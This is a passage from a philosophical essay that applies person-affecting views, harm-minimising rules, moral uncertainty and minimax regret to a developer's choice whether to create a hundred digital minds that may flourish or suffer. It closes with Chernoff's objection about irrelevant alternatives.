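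- Going on to the third leads either to both having −2 or to Alice being alone with −1.

The chooser will in fact stop at the first choice, so only Alice counts there, and the best plan for her is to continue and collect the 2. But by stipulation, anyone who reached the later choices would end up with Alice and Bob both at −2, so Bob would count at those choices. The best plan from there leaves Alice alone with −1. Each instruction is right by the theory's standard, but following them all gives Alice −1 when she could have had 1, and nobody else exists in either outcome.

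The first of these cases describes a fairly ordinary worry. A government might refuse to allow digital minds because it expects courts and voters to take their interests seriously once they exist, even though some arrangement would have been better for everyone.

### Two buttons

Adelstein (2024) argues in *The Sequence Argument Against the Procreation Asymmetry* that anyone who accepts some modest principles must also accept that there is a reason to create happy people. The argument involves two buttons. The first creates a happy person who will live to 70 and gives a 70-year-old stranger an extra year of life. The second cancels the stranger's extra year before it comes and lets the new person live to 90.

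Each button seems worth pressing. The first is good for the stranger and bad for nobody. By the time of the second, the new person is certain to exist, and the twenty years they would gain matter more than the one year the stranger would lose. But pressing both only creates a happy person who lives to 90. If both are worth pressing, so is a single button with the same effect, and the asymmetry is false.

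The hundred minds fit the same pattern, though Adelstein's cases are about people. Suppose one step creates the minds with a total welfare of 50 and gives existing people 10. A second step then takes back the 10 and raises the minds' total welfare to 100. The result is the flourishing state in the original table, in which existing people gain nothing.

Some defenders reply that a world with an extra happy person is neither better nor worse than one without, nor exactly as good. A small bonus to a stranger would not settle the comparison, just as a small improvement in one of two very different potential spouses need not settle whom to marry. Adelstein answers that some bonus must be big enough to settle it. If a large enough benefit to an existing person makes the first button worth pressing, and a larger benefit to the new person makes the second worth pressing, the argument still works.

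The argument would fail if there were a limit on how well a life can go. Suppose the limit is 100,000 units, that creating someone requires a benefit of 50,000 to existing people, and that redirecting the benefit to the new person requires a gain four times as large. The new person would then need to gain 200,000, which is above the limit. Adelstein thinks this reply needs too many doubtful assumptions.

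The most promising reply, as Adelstein concedes, is to look ahead. Someone who knows that they will press the second button also knows that the stranger will get nothing, so they have no reason to press the first. Adelstein compares this to a person who was going to have a baby because it would benefit a stranger, but who changes their mind when somebody offers the baby 20 million times as much instead. On a person-affecting view, this refusal is coherent, because the stranger's benefit was the only reason to have the baby and accepting the offer would remove it. But it sounds absurd to turn down a baby because of a good offer, and the same person would prefer a button that gives the stranger and the new person 8 units each to one that gives them 10 each, if the 10-unit button were the only one that led to a further offer.

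Even if the sequence argument works, it shows only that there is some reason to create happy beings, and applying minimax regret requires knowing how strong that reason is. If good new lives count for a fraction $\lambda$ of their full value and bad ones count in full, then with the benefit of 10 to existing people, abstaining has a regret of $10+100\lambda$ and creating has a regret of 30. The developer therefore creates the minds if $\lambda$ is more than 0.2.

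In *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, McMahan argues that the full asymmetry depends on an ad hoc claim about how the good and bad parts of a life have value. A moral difference between harming and benefiting is more plausible, but it supports only a weaker asymmetry, on which there is still a reason to create lives worth living. This would put $\lambda$ above zero. Adelstein goes further and argues that there is reason to create a happy person whenever the person's welfare exceeds the burden on the creator, which would put $\lambda$ close to 1. The verdict is the same for any $\lambda$ between 0.2 and 1, so a developer who accepts a weak asymmetry can still reach the same verdict as the totalist.

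### Whether a copy is a new being

All these views depend on which beings are extra, and Thornley argues that there is no good way to decide this when one person becomes two. In his example, which follows Derek Parfit, surgeons could split Anna's brain and put each half in an exact replica of her body. The two resulting people, Lefty and Righty, would share all her psychological features. Without the operation, Anna's life has a welfare of 80. With it, her life before the split has a welfare of 70, and Lefty's and Righty's lives after the split each have a welfare of 100.

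If Lefty and Righty both count as extra, hard views forbid the operation, because Anna gets 70 instead of 80. But the operation seems good for Anna. If only Lefty had survived, Anna would have gone on to a wonderful life, and it is hard to believe that Righty surviving too makes things worse for her.

Perhaps Lefty and Righty each count as half a person who would have existed anyway. Thornley tests this with a different operation, in which Anna has 10 before the split and Lefty and Righty have 60 each. Counting halves gives 10 + 30 + 30 = 70, less than the 80 Anna would have without the operation, so hard views still forbid it. To argue that the operation is better for Anna, Thornley compares it with a split in which she has 10, Lefty has 90 and Righty has 10. If only Lefty existed, Anna would have 100 instead of 80, and adding Righty shouldn't harm her. Giving Lefty and Righty 60 each instead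 lowers Lefty's welfare by 30 and raises Righty's by 50, which looks like a further improvement.

The remaining answer is that neither of the people who result from a split is extra. Views that accept this face the problems they were meant to avoid. If everybody on Earth could split into enough people with lives barely worth living, these views would require it, given the usual way of adding up welfare. They could also require splitting one person to make a new happy person when the same resources could relieve somebody else's suffering.

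A defender can say this is less troubling than it sounds, because splitting benefits the person who splits. Thornley replies that the benefit goes to the wrong person when somebody else is suffering, and that everyone left with a life barely worth living is a continuation of someone who could have had a wonderful one.

Splitting a person like Anna is science fiction, but copying a running digital mind would look a lot like it, and a developer might do it every day. Suppose a developer already runs one flourishing mind and could make 99 copies, each with a welfare of 1. If the copies continue the original's life, as Lefty and Righty continue Anna's, declining to make them has a regret of 99. If they are new beings whose happiness doesn't count, the regret is 0. The same developer may have had no reason to create the first mind. It is hard to believe that so much depends on whether a program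 starts from a saved state or from scratch, though someone who thinks personal identity is what matters may accept this.

### If someone else will create them anyway

Many person-affecting views exclude only beings whose existence depends on the choice. Thornley calls this position "necessitarianism." If a rival company will create the same hundred minds whatever the developer does, their happiness and suffering both count in full.

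If the rival would otherwise create the minds, the question is no longer whether they should exist but who should make them. Suppose existing people get their 10 either way, but the rival would give the minds half as much happiness if they flourish and twice as much suffering if they suffer. Leaving aside the 10, creating the minds first is then worth 100 instead of 50 if they flourish, and −40 instead of −80 if they suffer. A totalist and a defender of one-sided exclusion would both create them. If the rival would treat them better, both would leave it to the rival.

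This argument is convenient for anyone who wants to build digital minds and is easy to misuse. It applies only if the minds would exist regardless. If the rival will make a hundred minds of its own and the developer would add another hundred, the argument doesn't cover the developer's minds, because they would not otherwise exist. It also doesn't help under presentism, the view that excludes everyone who doesn't exist yet.

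It also matters whether the two companies would make the same minds, since different training could well produce different beings. Thornley imagines a choice between creating Healthy, with a welfare of 100, and Unhealthy, a different person with a welfare of 1. "Narrow" views permit either choice, because each person exists in only one outcome. "Wide" views match the two people up and require creating Healthy. On a wide view, the comparison with the rival still applies even if the minds differ, but a narrow one-sided view would give no weight to the developer's minds being happier.

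Finally, the developer may only suspect that a rival will go ahead. According to Thornley, it is still an open question how to extend person-affecting views to risky cases.

### Doubt between the views

Many people see some merit in both totalism and the procreation asymmetry. A developer who can't decide between them could treat moral views like states of the world, working out the regret of each option on each view and choosing the option whose largest regret across the views is smallest. There seems to be no published version of this procedure.

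| | Regret on totalism | Regret on the one-sided view | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared scale: create | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Shared scale: abstain | 110 | 10 | 110 |
| Each view's largest regret set to 1: create | 0.27 | 1 | 1 |
| Each view's largest regret set to 1: abstain | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |

If a unit of welfare means the same on both views, the developer creates the minds, as totalism recommends. Minimax regret would match totalism's recommendation whatever the numbers. The one-sided view has the same regrets for creating as totalism and smaller ones for abstaining, since it leaves out the lost flourishing, so including it never raises the largest regret of either option. A developer using minimax regret would therefore have to follow totalism even if they thought it almost certainly false.

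The developer can soften this by multiplying each regret by their credence in the corresponding view, much as Halpern and Leung weight probability distributions. On the shared scale, the developer then creates the minds if their credence in totalism is more than about 21 percent.

If the developer sets each view's largest regret to 1 instead, the options tie. This too would happen with any numbers, as long as there are two options and the views disagree, because each option has a regret of 1 on the view that opposes it. Weighting the views by credence breaks the tie in favour of the more likely view. If the developer can create any share of the minds and existing people benefit in proportion, the scaled rule recommends creating fifty, while the shared scale recommends about 79.

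So a great deal depends on how the two views are put on a common scale. Riedener (2019), in *Constructivism about Intertheoretic Comparisons*, introduces the problem with almost this pair of views, asking how reasons to create new people on total utilitarianism could be stronger than reasons to benefit an existing person on a person-affecting view. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, argue that some theories plausibly have no common unit. Their example is utilitarianism and prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off. Both theories agree that saving two similar lives is twice as good as saving one, but this doesn't fix a common unit, because the exchange rate it gives is 9 to 1 if the people saved are 16 years old and about 18 to 1 if they are 64.

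When theories share no common unit, the philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed treating every theory's best option as equally good and every theory's worst option as equally bad. Setting each theory's largest regret to 1 is a similar approach. Andrew Sepielli objected that Lockhart's rule is arbitrary, since one could just as well equalise the distance between the best option and the average one. Lockhart defended the rule as fair between theories, and *Moral Uncertainty* develops this defence into a principle of "equal say", which holds that a theory's influence should depend only on its credence.

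The book argues that Lockhart's rule fails this test when applied across all possible choices. Sophie is 99 percent confident in a form of utilitarianism on which the worst possible result is forcing 10 billion people into lives of agony, and 1 percent confident in an absolutist theory that sorts almost every act into right or wrong. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. The rule treats lying as being as bad on the absolutist theory as the agony of 10 billion people is on the utilitarian one, so she must not lie. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord prefer to equalise the variance of each theory's scores, which measures how widely the scores spread around their average.

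The scale used to compare two moral theories can unintentionally favour one of them. Suppose someone is unsure whether total or average welfare matters, and sets the scale so that the two theories agree about a world with one person. Total welfare will then determine almost every real choice about population, because one more life barely moves an average over billions. If the scale instead makes the theories agree about a world of $10^{100}$ people, average welfare will determine almost every such choice.

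The shared scale for the hundred minds has a better foundation than either of those. Totalism and the one-sided view agree about every choice that leaves the population unchanged, so a benefit of 10 to existing people is a natural common measure. Tarsney's *Intertheoretic Value Comparison* defends roughly this kind of comparison for classes of theories that share strong enough principles. If a developer finds this scale too generous to totalism, the verdict would change only once totalism's units shrank below about 27 percent of their size on it, the point at which a regret of 110 becomes 30. Equalising variances across many choices would probably shrink the units somewhat, because good new lives spread totalism's scores more widely, but how much depends on which choices are included.

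Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant take a bargaining approach instead. They develop an account that supports the practice of dividing donations among the charities that different moral theories recommend, in proportion to the donor's credence in each theory. A developer with equal credence in the two views might spend half the budget on creating fifty minds and the other half on existing people. But this kind of division works better for donations than for creating digital minds. A donation that one theory recommends is usually harmless on the other, but if the fifty minds suffer, the one-sided view counts their suffering in full, and the money spent on existing people does nothing to help those minds.

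## What if each created mind's own loss is counted instead of the total?

Some person-affecting views keep the total but leave some lives out of it, while others replace the total with each being's own loss. For each being who exists in an outcome, the developer works out how much better off that being would have been under the option best for it, then either adds up these shortfalls or finds the largest. A being who never exists has no shortfall. Each shortfall is a form of regret, calculated for a being instead of a state.

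Meacham, in *Person-Affecting Views and Saturating Counterpart Relations*, develops the version that adds the shortfalls up. He calls each one a harm, and his rule permits an option if no other option has a smaller total harm. Let $w_i(d)$ be the welfare of being $i$ under option $d$, counted as 0 if $i$ does not exist under $d$. The total harm of option $c$ is

$$H(c)=\sum_{i\ \text{exists under}\ c}\Big[\max_{d\in C}w_i(d)-w_i(c)\Big]$$

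Suppose someone can create two people, one at +5 and one at −5, or create nobody. The happy person could not have done better than 5, so their harm is 0. The miserable person would have had 0 by not existing, so their harm is 5. Creating nobody harms nobody, so the rule requires it, however happy the first person would have been. The rule also forbids creating the mixed batch of 95 flourishing and five suffering minds, because creating it does a harm of 2 and abstaining does none.

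When the same beings exist under every option, their best possible welfare levels are fixed, so minimizing total harm is the same as maximizing total welfare. Meacham's rule and totalism differ only when the choice affects who exists.

### Adding the uncertainty back

Meacham assumes that the chooser knows what each option leads to, so his rule has to be extended to cover the original hundred minds, which might flourish or suffer. One extension is to work out the total harm of each option in each state and choose the option whose largest total is smallest. Abstaining harms nobody in either state. Creating the minds harms nobody if they flourish but causes a total harm of 40 if they suffer, so the developer abstains.

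If the minds' work would benefit existing people by $G$, abstaining harms those people by $G$ in both states, and the developer creates the minds only if $G$ is more than 40. Under the one-sided count of good and bad new lives, the threshold was 20. They differ because the threshold of 40 comes from comparing total harms instead of regrets, and in the suffering state somebody is harmed whatever the developer does. Subtracting the smallest harm possible in each state gives creating a maximum regret of $40-G$ and abstaining a maximum regret of $G$, so the threshold returns to 20.

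Meacham also mentions measuring harm by each being's expected welfare. If the minds flourish with probability $p$, each has an expected welfare of $1.4p-0.4$, which is positive when $p$ is above 2/7. Maximising expected value gives the same threshold, but on this approach exceeding it only makes creating the minds permissible, never required. The approach also needs a value for $p$, which a user of minimax regret lacks. Thomas (2019), in *The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term*, treats the problem more generally, with principles that reduce any choice under uncertainty to choices without uncertainty.

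### Which mind corresponds to which

If the developer compares each being only with itself, the rule is a narrow view. It permits creating either Thornley's Healthy, with welfare 100, or Unhealthy, with welfare 1, since neither could have been better off.

Meacham's answer is to match beings across outcomes even when they are not the same individual. The matching has to meet four conditions:

- Each being has at most one match in another outcome, and no two beings share a match.
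- Anyone who already exists at the time of the choice matches themselves.
- As many beings as possible have a match.
- Where several matchings meet the other conditions, the one that gives the option the least harm applies.

Healthy and Unhealthy now match, and Unhealthy falls 99 short of Healthy, so the rule requires creating Healthy. Digital minds from two different training runs would match in the same way. If one run would produce a hundred minds at 1 and another would produce a hundred minds at 2, at no extra cost, choosing the first has a harm of 100, even if none of its minds could have come from the second.

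The matching also blocks the Repugnant Conclusion. Suppose the choice is between a hundred minds with welfare 1 and 101,000 minds with welfare 0.001. A hundred minds in the larger group have a match at 1, and each falls 0.999 short, for a total harm of 99.9. The smaller group has no harm, so the rule favors it. But the same arithmetic has a result that is much harder to accept. The rule requires choosing a hundred minds at 1 over a million at 0.99, because the larger group has a total harm of 1 and the smaller group has none.

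The fourth condition matters when a developer must divide computing power among minds. Suppose fifty minds will have a welfare of 1.5 and fifty will have 0.5, and the developer can choose which fifty do better. Comparing each mind with itself gives a harm of 50 either way. Meacham's matching pairs minds at the same welfare level, so the harm is zero.

The drawback is that a mind's "loss" may be only that some quite different mind would have been happier. Aaron (2023), in *A Less Bad Theory of the Procreation Asymmetry and the Non-Identity Problem*, avoids matching minds across outcomes by measuring how far a life falls short of what members of its kind can reach. A person who dies at 30 has missed more of a human life than one who dies at 70, regardless of who else might have existed. If there is no upper limit to how good a life can be, Aaron gives less weight to missed levels that members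 of the kind were less likely to reach.

That works fairly well for humans and dogs. For digital minds, it is unclear what counts as a kind (each new model, or all software?), and we have no record of how often its members reach any given level. Aaron also holds that we have a reason to prevent unfulfilled potential but none to promote good lives. This seems to count against creating any mind whose kind could do better, however good its life would be.

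### When every way of creating harms someone

Meacham discusses a choice between creating two lives at 5 and 10, creating two lives at 6 and 9, and creating nobody. Each pair contains somebody who is 1 short of a match in the other pair, so the rule requires creating nobody. The same thing happens with three lives:

| Option | Welfare of those created | Who falls short | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
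| Unequal lives | 1, 2, 3 | The one at 1, who could have had 2 | 1 |
| Equal lives | 2, 2, 2 | One at 2, who could have had 3 | 1 |
| Nobody | None | Nobody | 0 |

The rule forbids creating either group, even though every life here is worth living and the person who could have had 3 would presumably rather have 2 than never exist.

Meacham thinks the verdict looks strange only because either group would be permissible if the sole alternative were nobody, and people assume that adding an option cannot change this. In his counterexample, the options are lives at 5 and 10, lives at 10 and 20, and nobody. Choosing 5 and 10 is wrong, although it would be permissible without the better pair. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks an added option can never make another one wrong, but in his case the better pair remains permissible. With the three lives, each group makes the other wrong, so only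 the empty outcome is permissible.

This would come up constantly with digital minds, since somebody could almost always improve a design at some expense. Meacham does not discuss digital minds, and the numbers here are invented. Suppose the developer knows that the minds would flourish. A basic design gives each of the hundred minds a welfare of 1 and lowers nobody's welfare. A careful design gives each of them 2 but lowers the total welfare of existing people by 10.

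| Option | Existing people | Each mind | Total welfare | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |
| Cheap design | 0 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| Careful design | −10 | 2 | 190 | 10 |

A totalist chooses the careful design. Under Meacham's rule, the developer could create the minds with the cheap design if no other design were available. Once the careful design is available, the developer must abstain, even if that design would make existing people only a hundredth of a unit worse off. The developer could create the minds only with a design that is best for every mind and makes nobody worse off.

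A person's loss can be measured against an option that no sane person would take. *Improving Lives and Avoiding Harm* (Campbell, 2026) gives a version of a case by Jacob Ross. Anne can exist alone with a welfare of 1, Anne and Bob can have 10 each, or Anne can have −2,000 and Bob 1,000. The total harms are 9, 990 and 2,010. The 990 is Bob's supposed loss in the second option, and it exists only because someone could have tortured Anne for his benefit. A rule that minimises total harm therefore leaves Anne alone at 1, when she could have had 10 and Bob could have had a good life.

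### Objections that somebody could reasonably make

The natural fix is to rule out Bob's objection. Joe Horton proposes that people should act so that nobody can reasonably object. A person has a reasonable objection only if they exist, have not consented, and can point to an alternative that is better for them. Roughly, the alternative must also give a greater total of welfare, both to those who currently exist and to those who would exist under it, and nobody may have a reasonable objection to it. In Ross's case, Bob has no reasonable objection to 10 each, because the option he would prefer has a total of −1,000. Anne can object to being alone at 1. Horton's rule therefore requires 10 each, which seems right.

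In *The Procreation Asymmetry, Improvable-Life Avoidance, and Impairable-Life Acceptance*, Thornley found that the most natural reading of Horton's rule permits creating any number of people in agony for no gain. Horton replied that he had intended a different comparison of totals, which rules this out. Thornley's main objection also applies to the corrected rule. Suppose someone can create Amy alone with welfare 1, Amy and Bobby with welfare 49 each, or Bobby alone with welfare 100. Bobby can reasonably object to 49 each, since 100 is better for him and exceeds the combined 98. Amy cannot object to being alone with 1, because the only option better for her is the one Bobby objects to. So the rule permits creating Amy alone or Bobby alone but forbids creating both.

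The numbers would fit a case with two possible digital minds and one server. The developer could run only the poor design, and run it badly, run both designs well with a small loss of efficiency, or give the whole server to the better design. On Horton's rule, running both is wrong, but running the poor design badly is permissible.

Horton defends such verdicts with a simpler choice between creating nobody, creating Amy at 1 and creating Amy at 100. Creating her at 1 is wrong, even though creating nobody is permissible and no better for anyone. Thornley accepts the example but replies that it refutes only one general principle, and the judgement that 49 each must be permissible if 1 for Amy is permissible does not depend on it.

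### A tournament between options

Abelard Podgorski compares options two at a time. Someone who exists under both options has a complaint against the one that is worse for them, equal to how much worse it is. Someone who exists under only one of them has a complaint against it if their life there is bad. If their life there is good, they have no complaint against either option, but their life provides an "answer", which offsets other people's complaints against the option where they exist but cannot bring them below zero.

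One option defeats another if it has fewer unanswered complaints. An option is wrong only if some rival defeats both it and every option it defeats.

In the case of the three lives, all three options are permissible. The equal and unequal groups each face a complaint of 1 against the other, and neither faces any against the empty outcome, so no option defeats another. In Thornley's case, 49 each defeats 1 for Amy, and 100 for Bobby defeats 49 each because a complaint of 51 outweighs an answer of 49. But 49 each is still permissible because 100 for Bobby does not defeat 1 for Amy. Only 1 for Amy is wrong.

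The tournament also gives a sensible result for the two designs. The careful design defeats the cheap one, and neither design defeats or loses to abstaining, because the minds' good lives offset the complaint of 10 from existing people. The developer may abstain or use the careful design, but not the cheap one.

Thornley objects that the tournament can permit an option because a worse version of it becomes available. If the only options are Amy with welfare 100, or Amy with 0 and Bobby with 2, only the first is permissible. If Bobby alone with 1 is added as a third option, the second option defeats it and the first does not. The second option then becomes permissible, even though it leaves Amy with 0 instead of 100.

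This problem depends on Amy possibly never existing. If she exists under every option, and the same new mind appears in both of the others, Podgorski's rule compares those two by total welfare. Any option that the ruinous one defeats then has an even lower total, and the option with Amy at 100 defeats it too. Existing people are therefore safe from this problem, but one planned mind could still lose out to another.

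Campbell argues that no theory of this type escapes cheaply. He considers any theory on which, within population ethics, an option that harms nobody is permissible, and tests it on this case:

| Option | Ella | $n$ other people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −9 | Do not exist |
| 2 | 1 | 1 each |
| 3 | −10 | 1,000 each |

If only options 1 and 3 are available, option 1 harms nobody, so option 3 cannot be required. Adding option 2 should not make option 3 required, since option 2 is even worse for Ella. The theory must therefore permit option 1, in which the only person is miserable when everyone could have had a good life; permit option 2, in which each of $n$ people is 999 short, however large $n$ is; require option 3 after all; or hold that every option is wrong. Horton's rule permits option 1, which Campbell calls absurdly sadistic. He thinks permitting option 2 is probably the least bad choice.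 The tournament permits it too, since options 2 and 3 both survive for any $n$.

However, it has worse consequences than it first appears to. Suppose the cheap design for the hundred minds earns existing people a profit of 1. Abstaining would deprive them of that profit, so the cheap design defeats abstaining. The careful design still defeats the cheap one, by a complaint of 100 to one of 11, but it does not defeat abstaining, so it no longer rules out the cheap design. A profit of 1 therefore makes it permissible to give a hundred minds half the welfare they could have had. It also makes abstaining wrong, much as actualism did for Wilma.

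### The largest single loss

The developer could minimise the largest individual loss instead of the total. This is close to the Complaint Model, an interpretation of the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's theory that an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle permitting it. On the model, a person can reject a distribution of welfare if their complaint against it is larger than anyone's complaint against any alternative. A complaint grows with the person's loss and with how badly off they are. Apart from the extra weight for the badly off, the model is minimax regret with people in place of states of the world.

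Voorhoeve, in *Should Losses Count?*, explains the appeal of counting each person's own loss with the example of a council that can either improve a park or remove a wall that blocks Ann's view. Improving the park leaves Ann at 49 and Bob at 52, and removing the wall leaves them at 79 and 48. If the council considers only the worst-off position, it improves the park, because the lowest level is then 49 instead of 48. Under the Complaint Model, it removes the wall, because Ann would lose 30 if it chose the park and Bob would lose only 4 if it chose the wall.

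Voorhoeve rejects the model because of a case with 900 patients on the coast of an island, all with a disease that gets worse every day until treatment stops it. A one-way road connects them. If the doctor starts with patient 1, that patient waits one day, patient 2 waits two days, and so on up to patient 900, who waits 900 days. Starting with patient 900 takes a day longer, so patient 900 waits two days, patient 1 waits three, and so on up to patient 899, who waits 901. Patient 900 waits 898 days longer under the first route than under the second, while nobody waits more than two days longer under the second than under the first, so the model favors the second. But the second route makes the wait at every place in the queue one day longer, so the waits run from two to 901 days instead of from one to 900.

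Letting smaller complaints add up only when they are close in size to the largest does not help, because a loss of two days is far smaller than a loss of 898. Adding up all the complaints does help, since 899 patients losing two days each outweigh one losing 898. But Voorhoeve points out that for a fixed set of people, adding up losses is a roundabout way of maximising a total, so each person's loss matters only as part of that total.

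Voorhoeve considers only people who already exist. For minds that do not exist yet, Meacham's matching solves the queue problem whether the developer adds up the losses or looks only at the largest one. It pairs each place in one queue with a place in the other, so everybody is a day worse off on the second route, while the first leaves nobody worse off.

With the cheap and careful designs, both methods lead to the empty outcome, because abstaining causes no losses and so has both the smallest total and the smallest maximum. The two methods can differ when abstaining harms someone. Suppose creating a million minds at −0.4 would spare one existing person a loss of 0.5. Creating them causes a total loss of 400,000, so a developer who adds up losses abstains. The largest single loss is 0.4 if the developer creates the minds and 0.5 if not, so a developer who looks only at the largest loss creates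 them. Giving extra weight to the losses of the badly off would raise the loss to the existing person needed to justify creating the minds. Above that level, the number of miserable minds would still make no difference, even though number is the easiest thing to increase with software.

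## Does it matter that an option nobody takes can reverse the verdict?

Under Meacham's rule, adding a careful design to the menu made the cheap design wrong. Minimax regret is even more sensitive to the menu, because adding an option the developer does not take can make the developer switch from one old option to another. This violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which requires that adding an option not make someone switch between the existing ones.

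### Two reversals

In the earlier case, the minds would gain 40 if they flourish and lose 100 if they suffer, and the developer abstains. Now somebody proposes a reckless project that would run far more minds with no testing. Its value is 500 if those minds flourish and −1,000 if they suffer.

| | Minds would flourish | Minds would suffer | Largest regret without the project | Largest regret with it |
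|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 40 | −100 | 100 | 460 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 40 | 500 |
| Reckless project | 500 | −1,000 | – | 1,000 |

The developer rejects the reckless project but now creates the minds. The project raises the best result in the flourishing state from 40 to 500, which adds 460 to the regret of both old options there. The regret of 100 that counted against creating is now too small to affect the choice. A less extreme project, with payoffs of 101 or −101, would also lead the developer to create, because the largest regret would be 100 for creating and 101 for both abstaining and the project.

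The reversal can go the other way in the running example, where the hundred minds gain 100 or lose 40 and the rule favours creating them. Suppose the developer could instead spend the money protecting similar minds that other companies already run. This programme is worth 80 if such minds suffer and −20 if they flourish, since it then only gets in the way.

| | Minds would flourish | Minds would suffer | Largest regret without the programme | Largest regret with it |
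|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create | 100 | −40 | 40 | 120 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Protection programme | −20 | 80 | – | 120 |

The developer now abstains and does not run the programme either. Any programme with a cost of 20 and a benefit between 60 and 120 would have this effect.

Both cases assume that the developer must take one option whole. If payoffs are proportional and the developer can split its resources, the best split in the running example is fifty minds and half the programme. That yields 40 if the minds flourish and 20 if they suffer, which beats abstaining in both states. In the other case the rule would recommend a third of the reckless project and no ordinary creation, with a loss of 333 if the minds suffer. In both cases the developer now uses the added option, so it is no longer irrelevant. But splitting doesn't restore independence in general. Savage showed that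 even when the chooser can mix options by lottery, adding an option can lead them to drop everything they would have used before without using the new option.

### Chernoff's objection and Savage's replies

The statistician Herman Chernoff raised the problem in 1954. In his example, minimax regret picks the third of four strategies, but picks the second if the fourth becomes unavailable. He thought it a very serious objection that an "undesirable strategy" could influence the choice among the rest. Manski (2019) points out in *Econometrics For Decision Making* that Chernoff gave no argument beyond his own sense of what a reasonable criterion should do, though some modern decision theorists, including Ken Binmore, agree with him.

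Savage illustrated the objection with a customer who tells the butcher that, since he has geese, she will take a duck instead of a chicken or a ham. He agreed that it would be absurd to accept such a pattern while claiming that the rule finds the best available option, but he knew of nobody who claimed this. He took minimax regret to be only a rule of thumb, useful where the idea of a "best" option is impractical, either because people don't believe in personal probabilities or because theirs are too vague. Anyone with a consistent idea of what is best has a ranking of all the options, and if that ranking also satisfies another of Savage's principles, they practically have probabilities already.

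That principle, the sure-thing principle, is roughly that a result two options share should not affect the choice between them. Maximin satisfies independence, because an option's worst payoff doesn't depend on which other options are available, but it violates the sure-thing principle. If two options would both lose 1,000 in some state and nothing worse can happen, maximin ranks them equal however much they differ in other states.

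Savage also thought the shift quite natural for a group. A banquet committee about to order chicken might learn that goose is available and compromise on duck. The earlier committee of an optimist and a pessimist about the hundred minds fits this story. The optimist ranks creating first, abstaining second and the protection programme last, and the pessimist ranks them in the opposite order. Abstaining is a compromise only when the programme is available, because otherwise it is the pessimist's first choice.

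The compromise is less convincing with the reckless project, even though creating is again everybody's second choice. The optimist gains 40 and the pessimist loses 100 in moving from abstaining to creating, whether or not anyone has proposed the project. The optimist gets their way only because they have already given up so much by not getting the project, and the pessimist could fairly call that a bad reason. Deciding this way also gives each member a motive to propose extravagant ideas.

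Manski defends minimax regret for a single chooser. He thinks violating independence matters only if it makes someone worse off. The rule never forces a chooser to take a dominated option, meaning one that is no better than some other option in any state and worse in at least one. If a single option has the smallest maximum regret, nothing on the menu dominates it. If several tie, at least one of them is generally undominated. Manski adds that people need to choose reasonably from the menu they actually face, but need not be consistent across menus they only imagine.

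This is a good answer for a developer who makes one decision, but it is less satisfying for a regulator who makes many. Suppose two companies ask permission to create identical batches of a hundred minds. Only one of them could run the protection programme, and neither intends to. The regulator would approve one batch and refuse the other. Each menu contains only options that the company really has, and it is hard to see how the regulator could justify the decision to the company it refused.

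### How far an extra option can move the choice

Anderson and Zachary show that these reversals are easy to produce. If an option is better than every other in at least one state, somebody can make it the minimax regret choice by adding a suitable new option.

A short proof runs as follows. Let $y$ be the only best option in state $k$, and choose a number $B$ larger than every regret in the present table. Add an option $z$ that beats $y$ by exactly $B$ in state $k$ and is so bad in every other state that its regret there is more than $B$. In state $k$, the regret of $y$ is now $B$, and the regret of every other old option is more than $B$, since they were all worse than $y$ there. In the other states nothing has changed for the old options, so the regret of $y$ is still below $B$. The largest regret of $y$ is therefore $B$, every other option has a larger one, and the chooser takes $y$. (The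 construction that Anderson and Zachary print sometimes makes the bonus too small, but a larger one repairs it.)

Either side of the debate over the hundred minds can make its choice win by adding a suitable third option that nobody takes, whatever the original payoffs. This works because creating the minds is better than abstaining if they would flourish and worse if they would suffer.

Adding an option can also lead minimax regret to select an option that is best in no state. In the earlier menu with the small-scale option, which creates thirty closely monitored minds and yields 30 or −5, the developer created all hundred. If the protection programme joins that menu, the largest regrets are 120 for creating all hundred, 85 for the small scale, 100 for abstaining and 120 for the programme. The developer therefore creates thirty, the option with the smallest of these regrets. On another menu,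 adding the same programme leads the developer to abstain.

Anderson and Zachary note that the result also holds when the planner measures regret from the mean of the options, but not when the planner measures it from the median, which is less sensitive to extreme payoffs. They count this as an advantage of the median where someone might manipulate the menu, but it gives only partial protection. In the case where the minds gain 40 or lose 100, the median of the two original options is their average, 20 or −50, and the developer abstains. Once the reckless project is added, creating is the median option in both states, so creating has zero regret and the developer creates.

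### Why no regret rule avoids the problem without probabilities

Anderson and Zachary prove that only one way of combining regrets satisfies independence. Suppose a chooser ranks at least three options by a continuous function of their regrets, in which a larger regret never counts as an improvement. If changing the payoffs of one option never changes the ranking of two others, the chooser acts exactly like someone who assigns probabilities to the states and maximises expected value.

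The argument has four steps.

1. Take two options and raise the payoff of a third in one state until it is the best there. The regrets of the first two rise by the same amount, and by independence their ranking stays the same.
2. Repeating this for each state shows that adding the same list of numbers to both options' regrets never changes their ranking.
3. Suppose two lists of regrets, $R$ and $R+a$, rank equally. Then $R+a/2$, halfway between them, ranks equally too. If $R$ were worse than the halfway list, adding $a/2$ to both would make the halfway list worse than $R+a$, and so $R$ would be worse than $R+a$. The same reasoning works for thirds and every other fraction, and continuity fills the gaps. Equally ranked lists therefore lie on flat surfaces, which step 2 makes parallel.
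4. Parallel flat surfaces correspond to a weighted sum of the regrets. No weight is negative, because more regret is never an improvement, and the weights can be scaled to add up to 1, like probabilities.

Minimising the weighted sum of regrets is the same as maximising expected value, because subtracting the same baseline from every option in a state doesn't change how the options rank by expected value.

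In the running example, before the programme is added, the regrets in the two states are 0 and 40 for creating and 100 and 0 for abstaining. The programme adds 80 to both options' regrets in the suffering state, making them 0 and 120 for creating and 100 and 80 for abstaining. A weighted sum rises by the same amount for both options, so their order stays the same, but the largest regret rises from 40 to 120 for creating and stays at 100 for abstaining.

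So a developer cannot measure lost flourishing against the best available result, avoid using probabilities, and satisfy independence all at once. Chernoff's objection applies to every regret rule that measures loss this way without probabilities.

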